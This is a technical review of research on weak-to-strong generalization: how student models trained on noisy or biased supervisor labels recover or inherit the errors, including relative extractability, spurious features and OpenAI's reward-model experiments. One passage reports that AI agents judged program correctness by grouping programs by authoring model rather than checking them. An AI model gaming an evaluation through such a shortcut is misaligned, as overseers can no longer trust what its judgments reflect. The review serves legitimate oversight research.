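A simplified case shows how a representation can filter out label errors. Suppose a linear probe (the head) trains on 1,000 examples labeled +1 or −1. Each direction in the representation gives a list of 1,000 numbers, one per example, and a direction is strong if its numbers vary a lot. If the head can use only the k = 10 strongest directions, its outputs must be a weighted sum of those ten lists. A least-squares fit picks the sum closest to the labels, which projects the list of labels onto the 10-dimensional span of the ten lists.

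Let y be the list of correct labels, and assume that it lies in this span. Each weak label is correct with probability 0.7 and flipped with probability 0.3, so on average it equals 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the correct label. The list of weak labels is therefore

ỹ = 0.4y + e

where e is noise that averages zero. The size of each part can be measured by its energy, the sum of its squared entries. The signal 0.4y has energy 1,000 × 0.4² = 160. All the labels together have energy 1,000, which leaves an expected 840 for the noise, or 0.84 per example.

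The projection keeps the whole signal because y is in the span. The noise is random and spread evenly, on average, across the 1,000 possible directions. Its average energy is 0.84 in each direction, and so 8.4 in the ten that the head can use. The projection therefore reduces the noise from more than five times the signal's energy to about a twentieth of it.

For a typical example, the head's output is 0.4 in favour of the correct answer, plus noise with a standard deviation of about √(8.4/1,000) ≈ 0.09. The noise would have to exceed four standard deviations to change the answer, so the head classifies almost every example correctly, including the 300 or so with wrong labels. At a flip rate of 40%, the signal shrinks to 0.2 and the noise hardly changes, so the margin is only about two standard deviations.

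Each additional direction the head can use adds 0.84 of noise. The noise equals the signal at about 190 directions, and at 1,000 the head can reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. The target also has to be among the strong directions. The head would discard a concept found only in weak directions along with the noise, even if a probe with plenty of correct labels could read it. Resistance to random errors therefore depends on the concept's prominence as well as its accessibility.

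### Does pretraining produce such a representation?

*Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise* (Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, contrastive pretraining helps a network resist wrong labels. Contrastive learning trains a network on unlabelled images to give similar representations to altered copies of one image, such as a cropped and a blurred version, and different representations to different images. *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise* (Ghosh and Lan, 2021) had already found that networks pretrained this way could then do very well under heavy label noise, even with ordinary training.

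The proof assumes that the data fall into sub-classes, such as apples and oranges within fruit, and that altered copies of an example rarely look like members of another sub-class. The representation then has one strong direction per sub-class and only weak directions otherwise, and the correct labels lie mostly along the strong ones. When the label noise is random, the main noise term in the error bound is proportional to the number of sub-classes divided by the number of examples, which is the share k/n from the derivation above with one direction per sub-class.

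A second theorem covers errors that depend on the class. With ten classes of equal size and ideal sub-classes, the head can recover every correct label with up to 90% of labels wrong if the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes. If all the errors in a sub-class go to the same wrong class, the limit is 50%. In effect, the head learns the most common label in each sub-class. If a supervisor gives most of one small sub-class the same wrong label, the head would learn that label there, even if the supervisor's overall error rate is low.

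On CIFAR-10, a contrastively pretrained network with ordinary fine-tuning reached 88.8% accuracy at 20% random label noise, 82.8% at 50% and 72.0% at 80%. The best specialised method without this pretraining reached 90.6%, 87.7% and 69.5%, so pretraining alone did better only at 80% noise. Size also helped. With the same additional technique applied to both, a network with 46 times as many parameters scored 90.8% at 80% noise, against 74.8% for the smaller one.

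Xue and colleagues also examined what pretraining changes when every layer trains. They looked at how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, which determines what it learns first. Pretraining hardly improved the match between the correct labels and the directions in which the outputs respond strongly. Mostly, it made the weak directions much weaker, and a network needs those to memorize random errors. A student could therefore become more resistant to noise without representing the target any better.

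### Why early stopping works

Real training doesn't limit the head to ten directions, but stopping early has a similar effect. If a linear head starts from zero and trains by gradient descent on squared error, the share of the labels that it has fitted along direction j after t steps is

1 − (1 − ηλⱼ)ᵗ

Here λⱼ is the strength of the direction (the sum of its squared values over the examples) and η is the step size. Suppose the ten strong directions are 100 times as strong as the other 990, with ηλ equal to 0.1 and 0.001. In the example with 30% random flips, the energies in the head's output are then:

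| Training steps | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 158 | 10 |
| 500 | 160 | 137 |
| 5,000 | 160 | 829 |

After 50 steps, the head has learned almost all of the signal and little of the noise, so what it learns later is almost all noise. The gap in strength also explains a long level phase like BERT's, because for a while the head has finished learning the strong directions and barely begun learning the weak ones. Fine-tuning also changes the features, so this is only an approximation for whole networks. The best stopping point also depends on the problem. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that for a simple two-layer student, the stopping time and the target determine whether the student's error falls to the order of the square of its teacher's, improves by less, or doesn't improve. Burns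 and colleagues (2023) saw students overfit to weak labels in some experiments.

Tänzer and colleagues used correct validation labels to decide when to stop training in their BERT experiments, according to Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, showed that noisy validation labels are often enough. This works for random errors because agreement with the noisy labels rises with true accuracy. If 30% of binary validation labels are flipped at random, a model with true accuracy a agrees with 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a of them, so agreement peaks when true accuracy does.

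### Errors that the student can represent

Now suppose the supervisor calls an answer correct exactly when it repeats words from the question, and that this is right for 70% of answers, so the labels are as accurate as before. Suppose also that the student represents word overlap strongly, so that one of the ten directions is the part of overlap that is uncorrelated with correctness. The errors follow this direction. Their energy is still 840, but the projection now keeps all of it instead of 8.4. The head reproduces all the supervisor's labels and scores 70%, for a PGR of 0.

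Early stopping no longer helps, because the head learns the wrong labels as fast as the correct ones. After 50 steps, the head would already have 831 of the 840 units. Noisy validation labels would make the problem worse, because a head that copied the supervisor would agree with all of them, while a head that had learned the correct labels would agree with only 70%.

Many cases will fall between these extremes. On a mislabelled example, the noise is 1.4 in the wrong direction, because it has to cancel the signal of 0.4 and then reach −1. If the strong directions capture a share s of the noise energy, the head's average output on mislabelled examples is 0.4 − 1.4s in favour of the correct answer. For random errors, s is 0.01 and the output is 0.39. The output turns negative when s exceeds about 0.29. So the student can correct many of its supervisor's errors even if it partly represents their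 cause, but not if it represents the cause well.

In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues put a pink pixel in one of ten positions on each CIFAR-10 image and made the position the correct label. The wrong labels were the image's original category, such as cat or ship. A convolutional network, whose design suits it to recognizing objects, learned these errors easily. When 75% of the labels were wrong, a linear probe trained on correct labels could read the pixel's position from the network's representations with only 15% accuracy, where chance is 10%. The probe's accuracy was 100% for a plain network that is poor at recognizing objects, even though both networks used the same method for handling noisy labels. The convolutional architecture is better for ordinary photographs but did worse here because the noise was easier for it to learn than the target.

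Zhu and colleagues compared how BERT handles random label errors with how it handles errors from the word-list rules that had labelled the Hausa and Yorùbá news stories in their adaptation experiments. With 70% of the AG News labels randomly wrong, accuracy fell by only about 10%. On Hausa, where the rules got about half of the labels wrong, it fell by as much as 35%. At the point of early stopping, a wrong AG News label had a higher loss than a right one more than 90% of the time. Loss was much less useful for telling wrong labels from right ones on the African-language datasets, which suggests that BERT was learning both at similar rates. Four methods for handling noise gained less than 1.5% on those datasets, even though two of them had the true error rates.

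The comparison isn't well controlled, because the Hausa dataset had 2,045 training examples and AG News had 108,000, and the languages and BERT models also differed. But *NoiseBench* (2024) found a similar contrast in models trained to find names. They memorized real labelling errors from the start of training, with no separate phase of learning the correct pattern, but memorized simulated errors much later.

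Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, held more conditions fixed. They fine-tuned a pretrained encoder with 395 million parameters to choose among named options, such as the department that should handle a message, and changed 20% of its 2,818 training labels. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.5% when the changed labels were random options. It fell more than twice as far, to 79.4%, when each changed label was the wrong option that models trained on correct labels ranked highest.

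A classifier that used only counts of words and character sequences lost 6.9 points with the random errors and 10.1 with the plausible ones. The encoder lost about half as much as this classifier with the random errors and about three-quarters as much with the plausible ones, so its advantage shrank. The result comes from one encoder run per condition. Unlike the random errors, the plausible ones were concentrated on one option per class, and that option was easy to confuse with the right one. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered more.

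### Language models and human preferences

Larger models don't escape the problem, even when the errors are random. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the accuracy of three language models on the sentiment of reviews after fine-tuning with flipped labels:

| Model | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
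| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

The largest model resisted wrong labels best, but the middle one did worse than the smallest, so size alone does not determine resistance. Llama-2 also scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with none, which suggests that single results here are unreliable. Wrong labels did the most damage in the layers that held the most information about the task, while early layers were nearly the same as after training on correct labels.

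*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) links resistance to wrong labels to the structure of the model's representation. It analyses models that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, assuming that the inputs form two clusters in the representation, one for each preferred response, and that labels flip at random. If the clusters are well separated, the error stays close to zero up to a flip rate that approaches 50% as the number of examples grows. If the clusters are spread out, the model needs many more examples to tolerate the same rate. The theorem covers only a limited number of training steps, so it effectively assumes early stopping.

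People's mistakes in comparing responses are unlikely to be random, because features such as length can influence them. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences they had flipped either at random or by length, with the length-based flips favouring shorter responses. When they flipped 20% or more by length, a method built to handle noisy preferences did worse than the standard method, which has no protection against noise. Their own method, which gives less weight to comparisons that a small change in the model would overturn, declined more gradually. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), two standard methods also lost accuracy quickly as flips that depended on the input increased. A method that modelled how the chance of a flip depends on features such as length did better.

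Results on random noise therefore apply to weak supervision only to the extent that the student finds its supervisor's errors hard to represent. According to the summary of recent theory in *Trust Functions* (2026), students similarly inherit systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data allows them to correct these. This is some cause for concern, because a small model's mistakes depend on features it can compute, and a larger model trained on similar text can probably compute most of those features too. The student's advantage would then have to come from representing those features more weakly than it represents the target. Researchers can check this by applying the projection argument to both models' representations, as they began to do in 2024.

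## Which of two competing features a fine-tuned model uses, 2021 to 2023

A model can represent the right feature well and still use the wrong one after fine-tuning. When trained on MNLI, BERT learns to accept that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the second sentence only repeats words from the first. Yet a probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with more than 90% accuracy. The training data also favour the right feature, since about 10% of the examples with this kind of overlap contradict the shortcut. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked why a model would prefer the weaker feature when it could use either. Models still relied on word overlap in *UNMASK* (2026), where three measures of it each shifted the predictions of two architectures on MNLI by 11 to 15 percentage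 points.

### Relative extractability

Lovering and colleagues proposed that the feature a model uses depends on how accessible each feature is after pretraining, which they call extractability, and on how much evidence the training data contain against the wrong one. They define a target feature as one that determines the label in every example, and a spurious feature as one that often occurs with the target but does not determine the label. Word overlap, the rival concept in the earlier examples, is a spurious feature.

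| Features present | Correct label | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | Yes |
| Spurious only | 0 | In varying amounts |
| Target only | 1 | No |

The spurious-only rate is the share of training examples that have the spurious feature but not the target feature. At 0%, the two features always agree, so the labels give no reason to prefer either, and each spurious-only example added is evidence against the spurious feature.

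To compare the features themselves, Lovering and colleagues divide one codelength by the other:

relative extractability = MDL(spurious) / MDL(target)

Voita and Titov's codelength is an estimate of minimum description length (MDL). If the spurious feature has an MDL of 50 bits and the target has one of 200, the ratio of the first to the second is 0.25 and the target is harder to learn. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier. The ratio measures prominence only relative to one competing feature, which the researcher has to name and label.

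Lovering and colleagues let all the model's weights train when they computed codelength, rather than training a probe on frozen activations. Their codelength therefore measures how quickly the whole model learns a feature when nothing competes with it. This matches ordinary fine-tuning more closely, but it also makes a correlation with fine-tuning less surprising. Their results don't show that a linear probe on frozen activations would predict equally well.

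### Number sequences and grammar

The first experiment used 200,000 sequences of ten numbers and a small LSTM without pretraining. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. Lovering and colleagues tried four target features and replaced between 0% and 50% of the training data with sequences that had only the spurious feature.

| Target feature | Codelength of target (kbits) | Relative extractability |
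|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The first two numbers match | 176 | 0.002 |
| Any two neighbouring numbers match | 242 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers match | 398 | 0.001 |

The LSTM made no errors when the target was the presence of a 1 and at least 0.1% of the sequences (200) were spurious-only, but when the target was a match between the first and last numbers, it kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the sequences gave evidence against doing so. The two longest codes exceed the 200 kbits needed to encode the labels without a model, because the LSTM overfitted the small early blocks. These codes indicate that the features were very hard to learn, but the exact ratios are not very informative.

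The second experiment tested language models on 20 datasets of English sentences, which Lovering and colleagues generated from templates. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one dataset, the target feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. "The teachers of the lawyer sing" has both features, while "The teachers of the lawyer sings" has only the spurious one. Each dataset began with 2,000 training examples. For each model, the researchers recorded the lowest spurious-only rate at which its F-score exceeded 0.99 out of 1.

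The models tested were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 (which normally produces its answers as text) and a baseline LSTM that used GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. The figures below are rank correlations with that lowest rate across the 20 datasets.

| Model | Target's codelength | Spurious feature's codelength | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
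| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| GloVe baseline | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

The negative correlations in the last column mean that models needed less evidence when the target was relatively easy to learn. When the target was easier to learn than the spurious feature, models often used it even at a rate of 0%, where the labels fit both features equally well.

The target's codelength alone was a poor predictor, and for RoBERTa the spurious feature's codelength alone predicted almost as well as the ratio. This is partly because the 20 datasets varied much more in how hard the spurious feature was to learn than in how hard the target was to learn.

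The exceptions limit how far the individual correlations can be relied on. The GloVe baseline learned only 11 of the 20 targets even when no spurious feature competed with them. When Lovering and colleagues replaced codelength with a closely related measure, the area under the validation loss curve, GloVe's correlation disappeared (0.02), BERT's weakened to −0.64 and T5's strengthened to −0.81. T5 also needed more evidence than the other pretrained models, possibly because the researchers had replaced its usual text output with a linear classifier. The 20 datasets are also not fully independent, since they share three grammatical phenomena.

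The language test also contained no target-only sentences, which are hard to generate, so a model that wrongly required both features would have scored perfectly. If a weak supervisor's student made this mistake, it would reject every correct answer that doesn't repeat words from the question.

Lovering and colleagues say they did not establish causation. One could test for it by training a model on a related task that makes the target more accessible, then checking whether the model needs less evidence.

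### The same competition in reinforcement learning

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text and receives a score instead of a correct answer. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether the same pattern holds under this kind of training. They added short prefixes to the openings of film reviews and had GPT-2 continue them. They gave higher rewards to positive text when the target feature was present and to negative text when it was absent.

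| Target feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | Spurious-only rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign after any hash sign | Hash sign | 1.33 | 0% |
| Dollar sign before any hash sign | Hash sign | 1.58 | 0% |
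| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | 0% |

The last column gives the rate at which GPT-2 earned a high reward on spurious-only prompts. The order is what Lovering's result would predict. The first and last rows use the same two features with their roles swapped. Cruz and colleagues also ran four tasks in which the reward depended on toxicity, with ratios from 0.29 to 3.42. At a rate of 0%, reward on prompts with only one of the two features again rose with the ratio.

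The 50% in the first row is probably too generous. At that rate, only a quarter of the training prompts have the target feature, and GPT-2's reward dropped sharply on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text every time, which earns full reward on spurious-only prompts without using the target feature.

Results on target-only prompts were mixed. More evidence against the spurious feature raised the reward on the rating task, but on most of the other tasks GPT-2 still did not learn the right rule. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature. The experiment, which covered a handful of artificial tasks, therefore supports the ordering more strongly than any particular threshold.

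Later work on other training methods found less regular results. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferences. Models often, but not always, did worse when the spurious correlation rose from 10% to 90%, and no method was best on every task.

### The losing feature often remains readable

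A model that relies on a spurious feature may still represent the target. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the standard version 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and reported its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

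| Training birds on matching background | Worst-group accuracy | Same, with backgrounds removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds could recognize the birds once the backgrounds were removed. Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the last layer of the standard network with a new linear layer, fitted on held-out images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. For hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where gender was the spurious feature, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. BERT improved less, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MNLI, where the spurious feature was negation words, and from 55.6% to 70.1% on detecting toxic comments.

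A model can also fail to learn the target feature. In one test, a small network was trained from scratch on images of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck, with each digit always paired with the same vehicle. A linear classifier could not accurately identify the vehicle from the network's features. A classifier could identify the lower half accurately when the pairing held in only 99% of the images, or when the lower half was something easier to learn, such as another digit.

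Pretraining explains much of the result on birds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), the same ResNet-50 reached 88.2% on the worst group with only its last layer trained on the bird dataset. Fine-tuning the rest of the network beforehand raised this to 92.9%. In the same paper, one training method designed to protect the worst group scored 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. After both networks got a new last layer, they scored 90.0% and 91.1% respectively, so the method had mostly changed how much weight the last layer gave to each feature.

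A student that copies its supervisor's shortcut may still represent the target well enough for a new last layer to recover it. Training that layer takes some correct labels, though perhaps not many. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reports that last-layer retraining can work with a handful of class labels, and that it needs labels for the spurious feature only to choose among models.

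### Debiasing can make the bias easier to read

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that training a model to rely less on a spurious feature usually made that feature more accessible in its representations. The methods they studied train a weak model to capture the bias, then use its predictions to reduce the main model's reliance on it. They fitted linear probes to BERT's frozen representations to detect whether every word of an input's second sentence also appeared in its first. They report compression, the codelength without a probe divided by the codelength with one, so a higher number means a more accessible feature.

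On MNLI, compression was 1.9 for pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. Debiasing also raised accuracy on overlapping sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, from 39% after ordinary fine-tuning to between 53% and 75%. The debiased models used word overlap less, even though their higher compression means it was easier to extract from their representations. Perhaps a model has to detect overlap to discount it, but the experiment did not test this.

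A model's robustness correlated positively with the accessibility of the bias in six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation words on MNLI, at −0.26. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and two debiased models trained on SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI, became more robust while word overlap became slightly less accessible.

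According to these results, measuring relative extractability before ordinary fine-tuning helps to predict which feature the model will adopt, but measuring it afterwards could be badly misleading about which feature the model is using.

### When the supervisor follows the rival

In the experiments of Lovering and Cruz, the training labels always followed the target feature. Weak labels change the role of examples that contain only the spurious feature. A supervisor that relies on that feature will mislabel many of them, and those errors give the student evidence for the spurious feature over the target.

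Take 1,000 answers to questions, of which 450 are correct and repeat words from the question, 450 are neither, and 100 repeat words but are wrong. The number of labels that each feature matches depends on how many of those last 100 the supervisor marks as correct:

| Spurious-only answers marked correct | Labels matching the truth | Labels matching word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 |
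| 30 | 970 | 930 |
| 80 | 920 | 980 |

With 30 errors, the truth still fits the labels better than word overlap does, but its lead has shrunk from 100 labels to 40. A student might still use the truth if that is the easier feature, but might not if word overlap is much easier. With 80 errors, word overlap fits better, and collecting more such answers would increase its lead. The student could then use the truth only if it were salient enough to outweigh word overlap's better fit. These predictions about students trained on weak labels are inferred from experiments with correct labels.

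The closest test is in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* by Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), who trained linear classifiers on frozen image networks, using four datasets with a known spurious feature, such as the background. They separately varied how often that feature conflicted with the target in the supervisor's training data and in the student's.

When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students improved on it more as their own data included more conflicting examples. When the supervisor had learned from data with few or no conflicting examples, students still outperformed it on all four datasets if their own data were equally unbalanced, but their gain shrank as their data became more balanced. This is expected if the supervisor mislabels the conflicting examples. In the accompanying theory, when the two models represent the spurious feature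 in unrelated ways, the student's extra error grows with the square of the difference between the shares of conflicting examples in their training data.

Liu and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to retrain each student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the labels less. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor was biased and the student's data were balanced, selecting confident examples tended to remove conflicting examples, and so presumably many of the wrong labels.

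These experiments support the claim that a supervisor's shortcut can make useful evidence harmful. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly links a student's shortfall to the supervisor errors that fall along the main directions of the student's representation. But Liu and colleagues did not measure how easily each student could learn the two features, so they did not test whether relative extractability predicts which students will gain most.

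## OpenAI's experiments on concept salience, December 2023

How much a student gains over its supervisor depends heavily on the task. Burns and colleagues tested base models, which have only been pretrained, from the GPT-4 family. They used 22 language benchmarks, such as judging answers to science questions, and the human comparisons OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. On the benchmarks, PGR was above 0.2 even when the student was vastly larger than its supervisor, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On reward modelling, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

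In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Burns and colleagues suggested that base models may not saliently represent which of two responses people prefer. To study salience, they prompted models and fitted linear probes on the benchmarks, and trained models on unlabelled task text for reward modelling. They used none of these methods on both kinds of task, so they did not measure whether preferences were less salient than the benchmark concepts.

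The contrast has other possible causes. The benchmark students stopped training when they agreed most with held-out weak labels, while the reward-model students always trained for one full pass over the data. Disagreement among the people who made the comparisons is a less likely cause, because random errors in the test labels shrink every difference in accuracy by the same factor, and that factor cancels in the PGR. Burns and colleagues listed the cause as an open question.

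### Prompting as a sign of salience

If a model can do a task from a description alone, the concept behind the task is presumably salient to it. On seven of the benchmarks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning on correct labels with two kinds of prompt. One only described the task, for example by asking for a 1 if an answer was correct and a 0 otherwise, and the other added five correctly labelled examples. Most models did badly with both prompts, but accuracy rose steeply with model size. With five examples, the largest models did about as well as fine-tuned ones on many of the tasks.

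Accuracy was lower when a weak supervisor labelled the five examples, but the largest students still did at least as well with these examples as they did after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. These models evidently needed little evidence to identify the task. Burns and colleagues cautioned that the pretraining text probably included the benchmarks in some form, which they expected to help prompting more than fine-tuning.

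OpenAI's results on chess puzzles show that weak supervision can make a student worse at a task it can already do. The models had seen many chess games during pretraining, and the task was to name the best move in a position. Larger models found the best move more often without fine-tuning, but for a given supervisor, the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the student grew. Some students with very weak supervisors were less accurate after fine-tuning than before.

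Burns and colleagues did not report a prompting test on the reward data. Wen and colleagues later provided some evidence when they tried to apply one of their AI agents' methods to Anthropic's production system. The method has a base model choose between two responses, A and B, and uses the strength of its preference to correct the weak labels. On the production data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. This is consistent with human preferences not being salient in base models, but Wen and colleagues suspected that they had elicited the preferences poorly, since they tried only a one-token answer.

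### Generative fine-tuning for reward models

Burns and colleagues tested the salience explanation most directly by trying to make preferences more salient without preference labels. They cited the earlier work on training with task text, including the network that learned sentiment from product reviews, as the reason to expect this could work.

Each item in the reward data contains a conversation ending with a user message, at least two candidate responses, and people's choices between them. Burns and colleagues left out the choices, paired each conversation with each of its responses, and trained the base model to predict this text, as in pretraining. Developers often start a reward model from a model trained on demonstrations of good responses, but here the text included the responses that people had ranked worst. Including only the preferred responses would have revealed people's preferences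 to the model.

Starting from the resulting model, OpenAI trained the student on weak labels and the ceiling model on the human choices.

PGR rose by about 0.1 to 0.2, at least doubling the usual 0.1, but the gain in accuracy was much more modest. Accuracy on the reward data ranged only from about 60% to 72% across all the models. If the supervisor and the ceiling were ten points apart, a PGR gain of 0.1 to 0.2 would be one or two points of accuracy.

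Burns and colleagues also combined generative fine-tuning with early stopping. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the single training pass, as it learned the supervisor's errors. Without generative fine-tuning, stopping at the best moment added about 0.05 to PGR. With both, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4. The two gains are roughly additive, which suggests that generative fine-tuning does more than delay the learning of errors. If it only did that, a student that already stopped at the best moment should have gained little from it.

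Choosing the best moment to stop requires correct labels, so the figure of 0.3 to 0.4 shows what might be possible, not what a usable method achieved. Burns and colleagues described it as competitive with the results on the benchmarks and chess. But the benchmark students had stopped according to weak labels, and using correct ones would have raised their PGR by about 0.1.

### Which models need the extra step

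Generative fine-tuning also makes a model trained on human choices more accurate. Comparing the new student with the old ceiling would therefore exaggerate PGR, which is why the ceiling model needs the extra step too. Even with this adjustment, PGR can be misleading. Suppose that the extra step adds two points to the accuracy of any model that receives it and has no other effect:

| Models that receive the extra step | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
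|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 61 | 70 | 0.10 |
| Student | 60 | 63 | 70 | 0.30 |
| Student and ceiling | 60 | 63 | 72 | 0.25 |
| All three | 62 | 63 | 72 | 0.10 |

Adjusting the ceiling lowers PGR from 0.30 to 0.25, which is still 0.15 higher than without the extra step. This increase comes from two points that the student gained from the extra step and its supervisor did not, which count as part of the recovered gap. The student has not become better at learning from weak labels. An increase of 0.15 is in the middle of the range that Burns and colleagues reported for their main experiment, in which the supervisor did not receive the extra step.

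The fairer comparison applies the step to all three models. Burns and colleagues also ran this version, described in an appendix, and PGR still improved. An equal benefit to every model therefore cannot explain the whole improvement.

Training on task text might have helped the student more than the ceiling without making preferences more prominent relative to rival concepts such as response length. Flipping 30% of binary labels at random shrinks the signal to 0.4 of its usual size, so a learner needs about six times as many labels (1/0.4²) to reach the same precision. A student trained on weak labels is therefore in a similar position to a model with few correct labels, and earlier studies had found that training on task text helps most when labels are few. Base models may also need practice with the format of chat conversations, which could help the student more than the ceiling.

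Probing the reward models before and after generative fine-tuning would have helped to settle this, but Burns and colleagues appear to report no such probe in the main text or appendices. Their only evidence that the fine-tuning made preferences more salient is the models' accuracy after training on weak or correct labels.

### Whether the text leaked the preferences

Some responses in the reward data may have come from people or from models stronger than the student. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the text could therefore leak information about quality even without the human choices. The conference version describes the procedure without this caveat.

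To see how such a leak could work, suppose an expert wrote one response in each pair, a weak model wrote the other, and people prefer the expert's response 65% of the time. The expert's habits recur throughout a response, so recognizing the author early helps a model predict the later words, just as recognizing a reviewer's attitude does. Generative fine-tuning could then make authorship easy to read from the representation. A supervisor that is right more often than not would also tend to favour the expert's responses, so authorship would fit the weak labels fairly well. A student that learned only to pick the expert's response would score 65%, which is respectable on this kind of data, without judging the content of any response.

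Wen and colleagues saw AI agents exploit authorship in a different task, judging whether computer programs were correct. The researchers had collected programs from various language models so that no single model's style would distort the results. The agents learned to group the programs by the model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.

A gain from this kind of leak, like a gain from leaked answers, would disappear for a system that is better at the task than any author in its training text. Burns and colleagues proposed collecting responses only from weaker models but left that for future work.

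The same objection applies to the benchmarks, since the pretraining text probably contained similar questions with answers. Burns and colleagues used images to test whether a student can gain without such exposure. Their students were two DINO models, which had learned from photographs without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier, which labelled 40,000 photographs. The researchers froze the students' representations and trained only linear probes.

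| Student | Supervisor | Student on weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students clearly beat their supervisor, although neither had seen a category label during pretraining. So, at least with images, a student can improve on its supervisor without having seen the answers before. The ceiling in this experiment is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on correct labels, so it also measures how accessible the categories are in the student's representations. The second student had a much higher ceiling and gained more points over its supervisor (7.6 against 4.1), but the higher ceiling also made its PGR lower. Whether accessibility predicts success can therefore depend on whether one measures success by points gained or by PGR, though two models are too few to establish a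 trend.

### Probes before and after training on weak labels

Burns and colleagues also asked how training on weak labels affects the student's representation. They fitted linear probes to the last layer's activations, just before the output layer, and averaged the results over some of the language benchmarks:

| Training of the model itself | Linear probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Trained on correct labels | 72% |
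| Fine-tuning on weak labels | Trained on correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | None | 82% |

The ten-point gap between the first and last rows means that the base model's final activations did not represent most of these tasks fully linearly. Fine-tuning on weak labels closed six points of that gap, even though some of the labels were wrong.

The same fine-tuned student was noticeably less accurate when it answered without the probe, so its representation contained more information about the correct answers than its output reflected. Burns and colleagues compared this to Kirichenko and colleagues' finding in image classifiers trained on biased data.

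The 78% result is diagnostic, because the probe needs correct labels to reach it. Anyone with a large set of correct labels could fine-tune the model on them directly and reach 82%. The probe would be more useful in practice if it needed only a handful of correct labels, but Burns and colleagues did not report how its accuracy depends on the number of labels.

They suggested a method that would need no correct labels. A student would first train on weak labels to make the concept more linear, and a linear probe would then learn the concept from weak labels alone. They did not report testing this method. The probe may learn the supervisor's errors as easily as the truth, because it trains on the same weak labels.

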